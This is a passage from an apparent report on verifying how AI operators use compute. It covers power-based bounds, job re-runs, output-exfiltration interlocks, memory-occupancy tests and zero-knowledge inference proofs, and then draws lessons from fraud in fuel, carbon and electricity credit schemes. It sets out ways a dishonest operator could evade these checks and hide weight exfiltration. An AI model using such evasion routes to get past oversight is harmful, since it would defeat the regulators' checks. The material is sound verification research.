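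The bound also meets a stricter standard of proof than the detectors, because it allows for anything the operator might do within the measured ranges of energy use. The detectors have been tested only against disguises their designers thought of, and a determined operator might find better ones. But the bound doesn't use timing information. A job within the energy allowance could still have the timing pattern of training, and the signature check might flag it as undeclared. Hidden inference would be harder to catch at a site that already does inference, because its pattern could match the declared work.

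Estimating operations from power therefore looks like the least promising of the uses for sensors that Baker and colleagues describe. Counting active chip-hours is much easier, and checking that the pattern of readings fits the declaration has worked in small tests. Sensors could expose an operator that left six days of work out of its monthly report. They would be less useful against one that reported every hour but declared 30% utilisation when its chips ran at 40%. The undeclared work would be 0.10 of capacity, well within the 0.34 that a power total cannot rule out even after the verifier has re-run the declared jobs at a known clock speed.

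## The case for re-running the work or proving it mathematically

A power meter can't show that the declared work took place. When Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a power total allows, they had to assume that the operator ran what it declared. The most direct way to check is to run the work again. If a job's recorded inputs produce its recorded outputs on a machine the verifier trusts, that confirms the record without relying on the honesty of whoever kept it.

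Auditors, cloud records, signed counters and sealed meters all require the verifier to trust a person or device close to the operator's chips. A re-run needs only a computer, which the verifier can supply. A mathematical proof requires even less, because the verifier can check it on an ordinary processor without seeing the model.

### How a re-run works

The operator first records each job's inputs, outputs and anything else needed to repeat it, such as the model's weights, the software version and the seed (the starting value of the random number generator). It then hashes each record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until only one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The operator sends the verifier only the root, which reveals nothing about the jobs. Sending it commits the operator to its records, because changing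 any of them would change the root. To show that a record was one of a million, the operator hands over the record and one hash for each round of pairing, about 20 in total.

The verifier then picks records at random. It must have the root first, because an operator that knew the choice in advance could keep accurate records for only those jobs. The operator opens the chosen records, a trusted machine repeats the jobs, and the verifier compares the outputs. In the running example, the verifier wants to confirm 45 million chip-hours of inference and 20 million of training. Repeating one chip-hour in a thousand would take 65,000 chip-hours, or about 90 chips running all month.

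For a language model, the trusted machine can read the recorded answer and check at each position whether the model would plausibly have chosen that token. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the positions at once. It also prevents one odd token from throwing off the rest of the check.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that customers of a closed model can't do any of this, because they don't have the weights, the hidden instructions or the seed. An official verifier could demand them, but the operator would still want to keep them secret. Cankaya therefore proposes repeating the jobs on computers with no outside connection. Taps on the network cables would collect the evidence separately, so that an operator couldn't commit to a set of jobs that its chips never ran.

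### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which checks training as Shavit's scheme does, by repeating short stretches between saved versions of the weights. Proof-of-training-data, from 2023, went further by requiring the developer to show what data it had trained on. The verifier looked for data that the developer had added or left out.

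Both methods had to allow for small numerical differences, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can therefore change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. AI chips split each sum among thousands of circuits, and the order of the additions can depend on the type of chip, the software and which circuit finishes first. During training, the differences grow as each step builds on the last. A verifier that tolerates them also gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat.

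Optimistic verifiable training, from 2024, describes a method meant to remove rounding differences between machines. An auditor repeats the training on another machine, and if the results disagree, the auditor and trainer compare saved hashes to find the first step where they differ. Both machines calculate with more digits than they need and then round. The trainer records which way it rounded borderline numbers so that the auditor can round them the same way, even on a different type of chip.

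If both sides use the same type of chip and fix the order of the additions, they can get identical results without the extra digits. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% of training time for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. In the running example, that would be between 0.3 and 1.6 million of the 20 million training chip-hours. The overhead is much higher when engineers split single layers of a model among the chips in a server, because the settings that make those chips exchange results in a fixed order reduce the bandwidth between them by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss, but until it exists, operators of the largest models would have a good reason to resist exact repeatability.

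### Limiting what can leave the building

Repeating the declared jobs doesn't stop an operator from running others. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a way to make those other jobs much less useful by restricting how their results get out. The operator's machines can reach the outside world only through an "interlock", a device that belongs to the verifier. The interlock can't read the encrypted traffic, but it records a cryptographic commitment to everything that passes through. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well.

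Neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The operator can repeat the computation on its own machine inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can repeat it on its own machine inside an enclosure that the operator controls, or the operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

The better the permitted computation predicts the output, the less room there is for a hidden message. If it gave a token the probability p, that token carries

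log₂(1 ÷ p) bits

of information that the computation doesn't explain. A token with a probability of one half carries one bit, and a token with a probability of 0.99 carries about 0.0145.

Some invented figures show what such a limit could achieve. Suppose a site sends out 100 billion tokens a day, and an operator wants to extract a secretly trained model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in total. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each token can carry 17 bits if nobody checks the outputs, and the transfer takes nine days. With a limit of 0.0145 bits per token, it takes 30 years. But a page of text describing the result of a secret experiment is only about 24,000 bits, and sending it would take less than two seconds even under the limit.

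The interlock therefore looks much better suited to rules against training large models than to a cap on research. The algorithmic improvements that worry Lifland can fit on a page, and an engineer could remember them. The ICML paper gives a design and the outline of a plan for a prototype, so it is still unknown how well honest outputs can be predicted at a busy site.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) work out more of the physical equipment in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They would tap every wire between a cluster and the outside world and record hashes of all the data, so that an auditor could later demand any part of the data for checking in a secure facility. The hashes would miss some of what a wire can carry, such as variations in the exact timing of the signals, so a separate gateway device would erase those variations. They expect a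 demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly inexpensive parts.

Companies may want some of this equipment to protect themselves. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that an attacker who controls a company's inference server could smuggle out its model's weights. Checking whether outputs match the declared computation helps against such an attacker for the same reason it helps against a dishonest operator.

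### Leaving the chip no room for other work

A verifier can also try to occupy a chip so fully that it has little capacity left. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tested four ways of doing this without relying on the chip's own counters or the operator's software (*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, 2026).

In the most practical of the four, the verifier fills the chip's fast memory with a large block of random data, which the operator can't compress. At unpredictable moments, once a minute on average, the verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip has to combine this number with pieces of data from across the block and return a hash. If the operator has moved the block to make room for something else, the chip must fetch the data over a slower connection and the answer arrives late.

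Monfared and colleagues filled 60 GB of an H100's memory, which is usually 80 GB, with a block of data. Moving the block to the server's main memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell where the block was stored. Running a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same chip took so much memory that part of the block was pushed out and the answers slowed down. The test used almost no extra power and barely slowed smaller models that fitted in the remaining memory.

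The other three tests occupy the chip's arithmetic units. In one, the chip has to solve puzzles that can be solved only by trying many inputs to a hash function. In another, it has to do long chains of multiplications in order. In the third, it has to multiply large matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the work in AI. The chip answers each test more slowly if it is also running a language model.

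The time a hash puzzle takes is largely luck, so the verifier has to average many of them. The times follow an exponential distribution, so the typical error of an average over n puzzles is 1 ÷ √n of the true value, and measuring the chip's speed to within 10% takes about 100 puzzles. The chains of multiplications give much steadier times. However, all three tests have to run continuously, and they noticeably increased power use. The hash puzzles and the chains also slowed the chip's legitimate work.

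The matrix test shows how a verifier can check an answer with much less work than it took to produce. Suppose the chip claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 32,768 rows and columns. Doing the multiplication again takes about 3.5 × 10¹³ multiplications. The verifier instead chooses a random column r of zeros and ones and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr,

allowing for rounding. This takes about 3.2 × 10⁹ multiplications. A false C passes with a probability of at most one half, so five rounds with different columns cut the chance to one in 32. All five take about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, roughly one two-thousandth of the original work.

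Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one, and they say the tests don't prove that a chip ran its declared job correctly. The memory test would be most useful for time that an operator declares as idle, which is 4 million chip-hours in the running example. The verifier could fill nearly all of an idle chip's memory, but on a busy chip it could fill only what the declared job leaves free. Some theorists hope to make the declared job itself occupy the chip by scrambling the program so that the operator can't reuse the memory for anything else, but the known scrambling methods are far too slow.

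### Proving an answer without revealing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs extend checking that takes little compute from one multiplication to a whole model. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves that a particular language model produced a particular answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* lists EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare as collaborators. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

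The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. After the model answers a request, a separate program repeats the calculation in whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem, and keeps all the intermediate results. The proof must show that these results follow from the committed weights, without revealing the weights.

*Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system, explains that FlashProve relies on Reed–Solomon codes. Such a code treats a list of numbers as points on a curve and adds many more points from the same curve. Two different curves of degree d can meet at no more than d points. If the code records 4d points, the encodings of two lists that differ in even one entry will therefore differ in at least three quarters of those points. A verifier that checks 50 of them at random has at most a (1/4)⁵⁰ chance of missing the difference. Related tests at random points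 check that the numbers satisfy the model's equations, and random masking keeps the weights secret.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At FlashProve's rate, that would take about nine seconds, though the two tests may have used different hardware.

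The proofs still take 70 to 95 times as much chip time as the widely used program vLLM needs to process the same text. If this ratio held for all 45 million chip-hours of inference in the running example, proving everything would take at least 3.2 billion chip-hours, or about 44 times what the operator's chips can supply in a month. Proving one request in a thousand would take 3.2 million chip-hours, about 4% of the month's total. Re-running the same sample would take 45,000 chip-hours, so keeping the operator's weights off the verifier's machines would take at least 70 times as much chip time. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that the comparison is with reading prompts, and models need more chip time per token to write answers, so the real ratio for a chatbot may be lower.

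The bigger obstacle is that commercial models don't calculate in whole numbers. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 answers from ordinary inference with the whole-number version of the model, and none matched that version's preferred token at every position. An operator would have to serve customers from the whole-number version, or the verifier would have to accept near matches, which prove less. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, reveals the model's architecture, and works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token.

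Song's FlashProve-Next is an attempt to prove ordinary inference as it runs in practice. The operator records intermediate results while the model answers, then proves that a random sample of the calculations is correct to within the expected rounding error. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix calculations. The method is still at an early stage, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

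Song designed the system for customers who suspect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, and its default settings are too loose for a usage report. They let a provider skip steps that account for almost half of the computation without any risk of rejection. In the running example, the skipped work could amount to 22 million chip-hours, about seven times the residual. Lowering the share that can be skipped to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work needed for the proof by about 6.6, and a provider could still skip 4.5 million chip-hours.

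### A blueprint for proving training

Training is harder to prove than inference because every step depends on all the steps before it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that a zero-knowledge proof would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, but claim that a different design could reduce the burden on the trainer to between 2% and 10%.

This design saves most of the work by proving only the steps an auditor selects. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's architecture, its initial weights and its data. During each step, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer, and network taps hash the messages between servers. The auditor later chooses a step at random. The developer loads the saved weights, repeats the step on its own chips and produces a proof that the results match the published hashes. The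 proof checks a random sample of the individual operations, such as one row of a matrix multiplied by one column, in the same 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic that the chips used.

For a model like Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a $100 million training budget, verification would cost an estimated $2 million to $10 million extra. Most of this would pay for making the training exactly repeatable. The developer would also have to store the weights, which take up 810 GB for each step, so keeping the last 100 steps would take 81 TB.

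These figures describe a proposal that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured parts of it, including the overhead of repeatability on the much smaller model, but they list 13 unsolved problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. Their total also excludes the overhead of producing the proofs, which they count separately. FlashProve's figure of 70 to 95 times measures that proof overhead, so it isn't directly comparable with their total.

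The blueprint covers only the first stage of training, and only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. FlashProve doesn't work for dense models, so no model could currently use both. But *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have narrowed the gap between proving and running a model so much in two years that real-time proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible.

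### Work that a valid proof does not cover

Even a perfect proof covers only the job it describes. Song writes that such a proof is about possession of a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what". The operator could have produced the record on other chips or at another time. In the running example, re-runs and proofs can make the verifier more confident about the 65 million chip-hours of declared inference and training, but they give no information about what happened in the residual 3 million. To learn that, the verifier has to tie the declared jobs to particular chips and hours, for example with network taps, memory tests or power meters. Re-runs also help the verifier interpret the power readings, because they show how much energy the declared work should have used.

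The operator can also exaggerate how much computing a genuine job needed. Baker and colleagues warn that a re-run can confirm a job's inputs and outputs even when its declared compute is too high. If an operator declared 5 million chip-hours for work that took 3 million, the residual would be 2 million chip-hours too low. Timing the re-run on the same type of chip would expose a simple exaggeration, but not a job that contained unnecessary work, because the re-run would repeat that work. To detect it, the verifier would need to read the code and judge whether a competent engineer would have written it that way.

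Proving that an answer is correct doesn't show who requested it, so a regulator that sets a minimum share for outside customers would still have to match the proven requests with accounts and bills.

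## Whether paid verifiers catch fraud: the record of carbon, fuel and electricity credits

Auditors would do this matching, and the companies they audit would probably pay them. The six companies in the White House pledge are to hire their own auditors. The AI Futures Project takes ship inspection societies as one of its models, and those societies charge the shipowners. Registries of fuel and carbon credits have relied for years on verifiers paid by the companies they check. The credits stand for things a buyer can't see, such as a gallon of biodiesel burned or a tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted. A certificate for 1,000 chip-hours of customer service would be similar.

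Fraudsters have sold credits for goods that did not exist and falsified measurements of real goods. Genuine certificates have been used to claim the same electricity twice, and thieves and tax cheats have exploited the trade in valid credits. Forest projects have earned credits by beating forecasts that predicted too much forest loss. A check that stops one of these failures often doesn't stop the others.

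### Biodiesel that nobody made

American refiners and fuel importers must use credits called Renewable Identification Numbers (RINs) to show each year that a certain volume of renewable fuel has replaced petroleum. A biofuel producer enters between 1 and 1.7 RINs per gallon in a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database. The RINs stay with the fuel until someone blends it with petroleum, after which the blender can sell them separately. A refiner retires the RINs it buys to meet its obligation, much as an AI developer would submit usage certificates at the end of a month. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Must Improve Controls and Integrate Its Information System* (2023), traders exchanged over 25 billion RINs in 2022, worth about $38 billion.

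Between March 2009 and December 2010, Rodney Hailey of Maryland sold over 35 million renewable fuel credits (RINs) for biodiesel that his company, Clean Green Fuel, had never made. The company had no plant that could make it. The EPA left buyers to judge whether RINs were valid, so no independent auditor had to approve them before a sale.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of "Clean Green Fuel" Sentenced to Over 12 Years*, two EPA inspectors visited the headquarters of the owner, Hailey, in July 2010 after a complaint. He could not tell them exactly where his plant was. He said that he collected waste oil from 2,700 restaurants whose names only his drivers knew, and then could not name the drivers. The criminal investigation began separately, after a county detective heard about the many luxury cars parked outside Hailey's house. Hailey had made $9.1 million, while the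 buyers lost over $40 million. The inspectors' visit exposed the missing plant, but he kept selling renewable fuel credits (RINs) for another five months. A compute registry would need the power to freeze an account as soon as inspectors failed to find the chips.

A visit would have revealed less at Washakie Renewable Energy, a Utah company whose owners handled real biodiesel. According to the EPA's *Los Angeles Businessman, Utah Fuel Plant Operators and Employees Sentenced to Prison* (2023), they bought fuel for which other producers had already claimed credits, exported it, and brought it back with altered papers describing it as raw material. Washakie then claimed to have turned it into biodiesel. The conspirators later moved millions of gallons around the US shipping system and made over $3 billion in bank transfers to make it look as if they were producing and selling fuel.

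Between 2010 and 2018, they claimed more than $1 billion in tax credits, of which the US tax authority paid $511 million. They also sold RINs for about $65 million. Investigators from the EPA, the tax authority and the Defense Department eventually uncovered the scheme, and in April 2023 five people received prison sentences of 6 to 40 years.

The Washakie fraud weakens the argument that a cloud provider's false records would fail to match its customer's payments, because the conspirators made their papers, shipments and payments agree. An auditor of customer inference could face the same problem if a developer secretly funded its own customers. Besides matching requests to bills, the auditor would have to find out who the customers were and where their money came from.

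*Owner of Florida biofuel company to serve 18 months* (Biofuels Digest, 2026) describes a similar recent case, in which a company generated over $7 million in fraudulent RINs. The owner and his general manager vastly overstated how much fuel they made. When auditors asked for more information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the two men lied about production and customers. Auditors who asked the customers directly would have had a better chance of learning the truth.

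### An auditor that found the fraud and approved the credits

Enforcement cases had invalidated more than 140 million RINs by 2014, according to Jones Day's *EPA Finalizes Renewable Identification Number Quality Assurance Program* (2014). Refiners that had unwittingly bought them faced penalties, and traders sued one another for compensation. The EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014) says the frauds also made it harder for honest small companies to sell their RINs.

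That year the EPA set up a voluntary programme of independent audits. An auditor registers with the EPA and follows an approved plan for checking that a producer's RINs are valid. The producer chooses and pays the auditor. The EPA gives anyone who uses audited RINs a legal defence if the RINs later prove invalid, which makes them easier to sell.

The programme's worst failure began in the programme's early years. From 2012 to 2015, Gen-X Energy Group and its partners falsely claimed enough production to generate over 71 million RINs, which they reportedly sold for $57 million. As part of the scheme, they drove the same material back and forth between plants and repeatedly claimed credits for it. Gen-X's auditor, Genscape, noticed a strange pattern of trucks entering and leaving a partner's plant, and suspected that finished fuel was returning as raw material. According to the EPA, Genscape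 had documented extensive evidence of the fraud.

In April 2014, Genscape told Gen-X to correct the problems. Genscape did not ensure that all of the corrections were made, and in September it approved the RINs after the president of one of the companies gave assurances. The EPA revoked Genscape's registration in 2019 and ordered it to replace more than 69 million RINs. Genscape appealed, saying that it too had been misled and had acted in good faith. In 2022 it settled by agreeing to buy and retire 24 million RINs over four years, about a third of the original number, and it has since left the business.

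In its 2014 rule, the EPA acknowledged that auditors would have a conflict of interest because producers would be paying them, and that an auditor who also sold a producer consulting services would have even more to lose by reporting a problem. It still let auditors sell many of these services, including the engineering review that confirms a plant exists and can make the fuel. The EPA feared that a stricter rule would leave too few auditors and raise producers' costs. A lawyer in its enforcement office later told the Inspector General's staff that the programme was ineffective because the auditors lacked independence.

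The EPA tightened the independence rules in 2022 and agreed to review each year which other services the auditors provide. Producers still pay for the audits, and the EPA estimates that only about 8% of RINs go through them. A compute registry would face the same temptation to relax its rules, because few outside evaluators of AI companies exist and the best qualified may already advise the companies they would audit.

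### Checks the database could have made

Software could have caught some false credits without an auditor. The Inspector General's staff registered a dummy company in a test version of the EPA's system, gave its plant a production capacity of zero, and generated 1,000 RINs. Producers already had to report their capacity to the EPA, but the system never compared it with the RINs they claimed.

The compute equivalent would be a certificate for work on chips that the operator doesn't have. Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips spent 4.5 million of its 72 million monthly chip-hours, or 6.25%, on research that a regulator had capped at 5% of the total. If the registry also accepted 18 million chip-hours of invented customer service, the total would rise to 90 million and the research share would fall to 5%. The invented hours would require 25,000 more chips running all month, so a registry could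 reject them automatically by comparing certificates with an independent chip count.

Loose enforcement of deadlines was another weakness. Traders had to enter transactions within five or ten business days, but the software required an explanation only after 30. In 2021, companies entered some transactions nearly 250 business days late. The EPA Office of Inspector General identified late entries involving about 98 million RINs, worth some $133 million. During such delays, traders can agree to resell RINs that the system has not yet screened for errors.

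The Inspector General's staff also reviewed 27 quarterly and annual reports, and every one lacked required information, partly because the EPA's own form left out required fields. The database of annual reports had no link to the database of transactions, so staff compared the two by hand and could not check every company. The EPA division that ran the programme spent about $3.8 million a year on it, or one dollar for every $10,000 of RINs traded in 2022. Its managers said they lacked the resources to verify transactions.

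The EPA agreed to start comparing fuel credits (RINs) with capacity and to verify a risk-based sample of transactions, but it did not expect to finish connecting its databases until 2028. A compute registry could avoid that delay by linking its records of chips, jobs and certificates from the start.

The Inspector General counted nearly 339 million fraudulent RINs since the programme began, with sales of about $87 million. Clean Green Fuel, Gen-X and Washakie account for about $131 million in sales, so the official total appears to omit some known fraud as well as any undetected fraud. Civil penalties were a modest deterrent for buyers. The Inspector General found that 68 companies had bought 164 million of the fraudulent RINs and paid $8.1 million in penalties, about 5 cents per RIN, although buyers must also replace invalid credits at their own expense.

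### Chinese projects that German officials could not enter

German fuel companies must reduce the emissions from the fuel they sell. Under a scheme that began in 2020, they could meet part of this requirement by paying for emission cuts at oil and gas fields abroad. A typical project captured gas that the field would otherwise have burned off. Private inspection companies verified the projects, and the German Environment Agency approved them and issued the credits. Most of the 75 projects were in China.

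The first warning came from outside this system. According to a question that members of the Bundestag put to the government, the environment ministry learned of irregularities at one project from an email in October 2023. Reporters from two German broadcasters, DW and ZDF, later compared hundreds of audit reports with satellite images and concluded that dozens of approved Chinese projects had not met the legal requirements. DW valued the credits from the suspected fraud at roughly €1 billion. According to another Bundestag document, a law firm working for the agency found grounds for suspicion at 45 of the 66 projects in China.

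The German Environment Agency made more progress once it asked to visit projects. Its *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects* reports that the organisers of seven projects withdrew their applications for 2023 credits after officials confronted them with inconsistencies and threatened an inspection. The agency refused credits to an eighth because satellite images and technical analysis showed that work had started too early. The eight projects had claimed credits for about 215,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The agency asked 21 projects to admit inspectors, and only five agreed without restrictions. The agency's president, Dirk Messner, said that satellite images and paper reviews were often not enough to uncover and prove abuse.

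McGovan (2024) reported in *German environment minister promises better fraud prevention* that Germany had stopped registering new projects. Germany has since withdrawn the credits of 30 Chinese projects, which had claimed 2.1 million tonnes, about a third of the 6 million tonnes that Pardafas' *German Environment Agency Investigates Fraudulent Climate Projects in China* gives for the 45 suspect projects. According to Dagens PS's *Storbolag köpte klimatkrediter i Kina*, six of the withdrawals are final, 24 projects remain under investigation, and the companies that bought the credits must cover the shortfall. *ExxonMobil Hit as Germany Revokes 2.1 Million Carbon Credits From Chinese Projects* points out that it is too early to call every project under investigation fraudulent.

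Berlin prosecutors investigated 17 managers and employees of the inspection companies on suspicion of fraud. They later closed the case for lack of evidence, Heins writes in the opinion article *How Much Longer Can China Be Trusted for Carbon Emission Information?* If that is right, an agency can find enough wrong with a project to withdraw its credits even when prosecutors can't prove that the people who approved it knew about the problems.

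A compute registry could register only operators who agree to inspections, so that an operator who refused entry would receive no certificates. This would matter most for data centres abroad, where a national regulator can't send its own staff without permission.

### Real equipment with false measurements

A site visit doesn't help much when the equipment exists and only the measurements are false. In October 2024, US federal prosecutors brought fraud charges against the former chief executive and another former manager of CQC Impact Investors, a developer of carbon-credit projects. CQC gave efficient cookstoves to rural households in Africa and Asia and earned a credit for each tonne of emissions the stoves were supposed to save. It estimated the savings by surveying a sample of households.

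Prosecutors alleged that CQC staff altered survey data to make the stoves seem more effective, and so obtained millions of credits the company was not entitled to. The registry, Verra, had issued the credits after accredited auditors reviewed the projects. CQC disclosed the problem itself, cooperated with the investigation and agreed to give up credits, and prosecutors chose not to charge the company. Its former chief operating officer pleaded guilty, but his plea does not settle the allegations against the other two defendants.

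In China's national carbon market, power companies must hold allowances for their emissions, which depend partly on how much carbon their coal contains. A company without its own laboratory tests had to use a default figure, which the government had deliberately set high. Testing usually lowered the reported emissions, so a favourable result saved the company money. In March 2022, the environment ministry accused four firms of falsifying data or failing to check it properly. They included consultants, a coal-testing laboratory and a company that verified emissions reports. Some of the false data came from samples that did not represent the coal the plants had burned.

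Government inspectors had found the problem by checking the samples and test records behind the verified reports. The ministry later lowered the default figure, which reduced the gain from cheating. Regulations in force since May 2024 set penalties for false data and bar firms from both preparing and reviewing emissions reports in the same province.

If a compute regulator assumed high utilisation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, it could create the same incentive as the coal default. An operator hiding other work would have a reason to falsify a test of its utilisation, because a lower result would make its declared jobs account for more chip-hours. The verifier could run the test itself on similar chips, and choose and collect any samples of job logs, so that the operator never handled them alone.

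### One unit of electricity and two claims

Electricity certificates can lead to false claims even when every certificate is accurate. European producers of renewable power receive a guarantee of origin for each megawatt-hour and can sell the guarantee separately from the electricity. Whoever buys and cancels it may claim to have used renewable power. Iceland generates almost all its electricity from hydropower and geothermal heat, and its producers sold many of their guarantees to buyers elsewhere in Europe.

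Industrial users in Iceland, including aluminium smelters, continued to advertise their electricity as renewable. In spring 2023, the Association of Issuing Bodies, which runs the hub countries use to exchange guarantees, suspended exports from Iceland over this double counting, but later let them resume. The national issuing body had checked that the power plants produced the electricity, but that check did not cover Icelandic companies' marketing claims.

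Serial numbers can't stop a company from repeating a claim after it has transferred the certificate. If a cloud company transferred a certificate for customer inference to its tenant and then counted those hours in its own published figures, the registry's records would still be consistent. To catch this, a verifier would have to compare the companies' public claims with the certificates each of them held. Two national registries could also certify the same chip-hours unless they shared the chips' identities.

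### Theft and tax fraud in the trade itself

The European Union's carbon market suffered two large frauds that did not require misreporting emissions. In one, during 2008 and 2009, traders bought emission allowances from other EU countries without paying value-added tax, charged the tax when they resold them at home, and disappeared before passing it on to the government. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that governments lost about €5 billion in revenue and that fraudulent trades made up as much as 90% of the market in some countries.

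Allowances suited this fraud because traders could move them across borders in seconds, with no lorries or warehouses to inspect. The registries recorded the transfers correctly, so an auditor who checked only the number of allowances would have found nothing wrong. France removed the tax from allowances in 2009. The EU then let governments make the buyer account for the tax, so the seller never received it and couldn't steal it.

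Thieves also broke into accounts at several national registries and sold the allowances. In January 2011, the European Commission halted most transfers across the system. The stolen allowances were genuine and had been bought by people who didn't know about the theft, which led to disputes about who owned them. The EU moved the accounts into a single registry in 2012 and introduced stricter identity checks, a second approval for transfers, and a delay that gave owners time to notice a theft.

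Compute certificates would attract similar fraud only if companies could sell them. Bornstein and Bedi's allowance market would need these protections from the start. If a registry recorded each operator's use and allowed transfers only between a cloud company and its tenant, thieves would have much less to steal, since a certificate for one tenant's jobs would have no resale value.

### Forests measured against a forecast

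Some carbon credits depend on an event that never happened. A forest-protection project earns credits for the difference between the deforestation that its developers forecast without the project, called the baseline, and the deforestation that took place:

credited reduction = forecast loss − actual loss.

Suppose a project forecasts the loss of 100 hectares of forest, satellites show a loss of 60, and the project gets credit for saving 40. If a similar unprotected forest nearby lost only 65 hectares, the project probably saved about 5, and seven eighths of its credits are for forest that would have survived anyway. An auditor could measure the remaining forest perfectly and still miss this, because the error is in the forecast.

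In *Science* in 2023, West and colleagues compared each of 26 forest-protection projects in six countries with unprotected areas that had similar earlier deforestation and other characteristics. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. For the 18 projects with enough information, West and colleagues estimated that only about 6% of the expected credits corresponded to real additional reductions. Verra, which had registered the projects after accredited auditors reviewed them, disputed the method. It has since introduced rules under which developers no longer choose their own baselines.

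The estimates depend on how well the comparison areas match, since nobody can observe what would have happened to the forests without protection. The same uncertainty means developers can exaggerate a forecast without forging documents, and both they and the auditors may honestly believe it.

The same failure would occur in compute reporting if a registry rewarded companies for computing less than they had planned. An operator might forecast 90 million chip-hours for a month, use the 72 million it had always intended to use, and claim credit for saving 18 million. Meters and re-runs could confirm the 72 million, but no instrument could measure what the operator had intended. A record of actual use avoids this problem because it contains no forecast. Bornstein and Bedi's grandfathered allowances fall between these two cases, because their baseline is a past year with bills and power readings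 to check.

### What a compute registry could take from these cases

Published scandals overstate how often verifiers fail. If an auditor rejects a false claim before the registry issues any credits, there may be no victim, court case or press release. Auditors may also deter people who would otherwise cheat. The Inspector General's totals do not separate audited RINs from unaudited ones, so they can't show whether the audits reduced fraud.

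Even so, paid verifiers uncovered none of these frauds. The first leads included a complaint, a report about luxury cars, an email to a ministry and a company's own disclosure. Government inspectors and academics found other problems by collecting their own evidence. Genscape's staff had the evidence, but their employer approved the credits. A compute registry that relied only on accredited auditors would probably miss fraud too. It would also need automatic comparisons with outside data, protected channels for complaints, and inspectors who don't depend on the operator for their next contract. Other fields have tested whether changing who hires and pays auditors makes them report more honestly.

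| Failure | Earlier cases | Counterpart in a compute registry | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods that never existed | Clean Green Fuel; some of the suspect projects in China | Customer service on chips that the operator doesn't have | A site visit before the first certificate, and automatic comparison with an independent chip count |
| Goods recycled to earn new credits | Washakie; Gen-X | Inference for customers that the developer secretly funds | Tracing the goods or requests to their origin, and the money to its source |
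| Approval despite evidence of fraud | Genscape | An auditor that ignores suspicious job logs to keep a client | Anomalies reported directly to the regulator, and a second audit by a firm the regulator chooses |
| Falsified measurements | CQC, as prosecutors allege; coal tests in China | Altered job logs or utilisation tests | Samples that the verifier selects and collects, with re-runs or sealed meters |
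| One good claimed twice | Iceland's guarantees of origin | A cloud company and its tenant both counting the same hours | Comparison of public claims with certificates held, and chip identities shared between registries |
| Tax fraud through trading | Value-added tax on EU allowances | Certificates traded only to collect and keep the tax | Identity checks on traders, and a rule that buyers account for the tax |
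| Theft of valid certificates | EU registry accounts | Certificates stolen and used to show compliance | A second approval and a delay before each transfer |
| Inflated baselines | Forest-protection credits | Credits for using less compute than forecast | Comparison with similar operators, or certificates for actual use only |

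## What made self-reporting more honest in other fields

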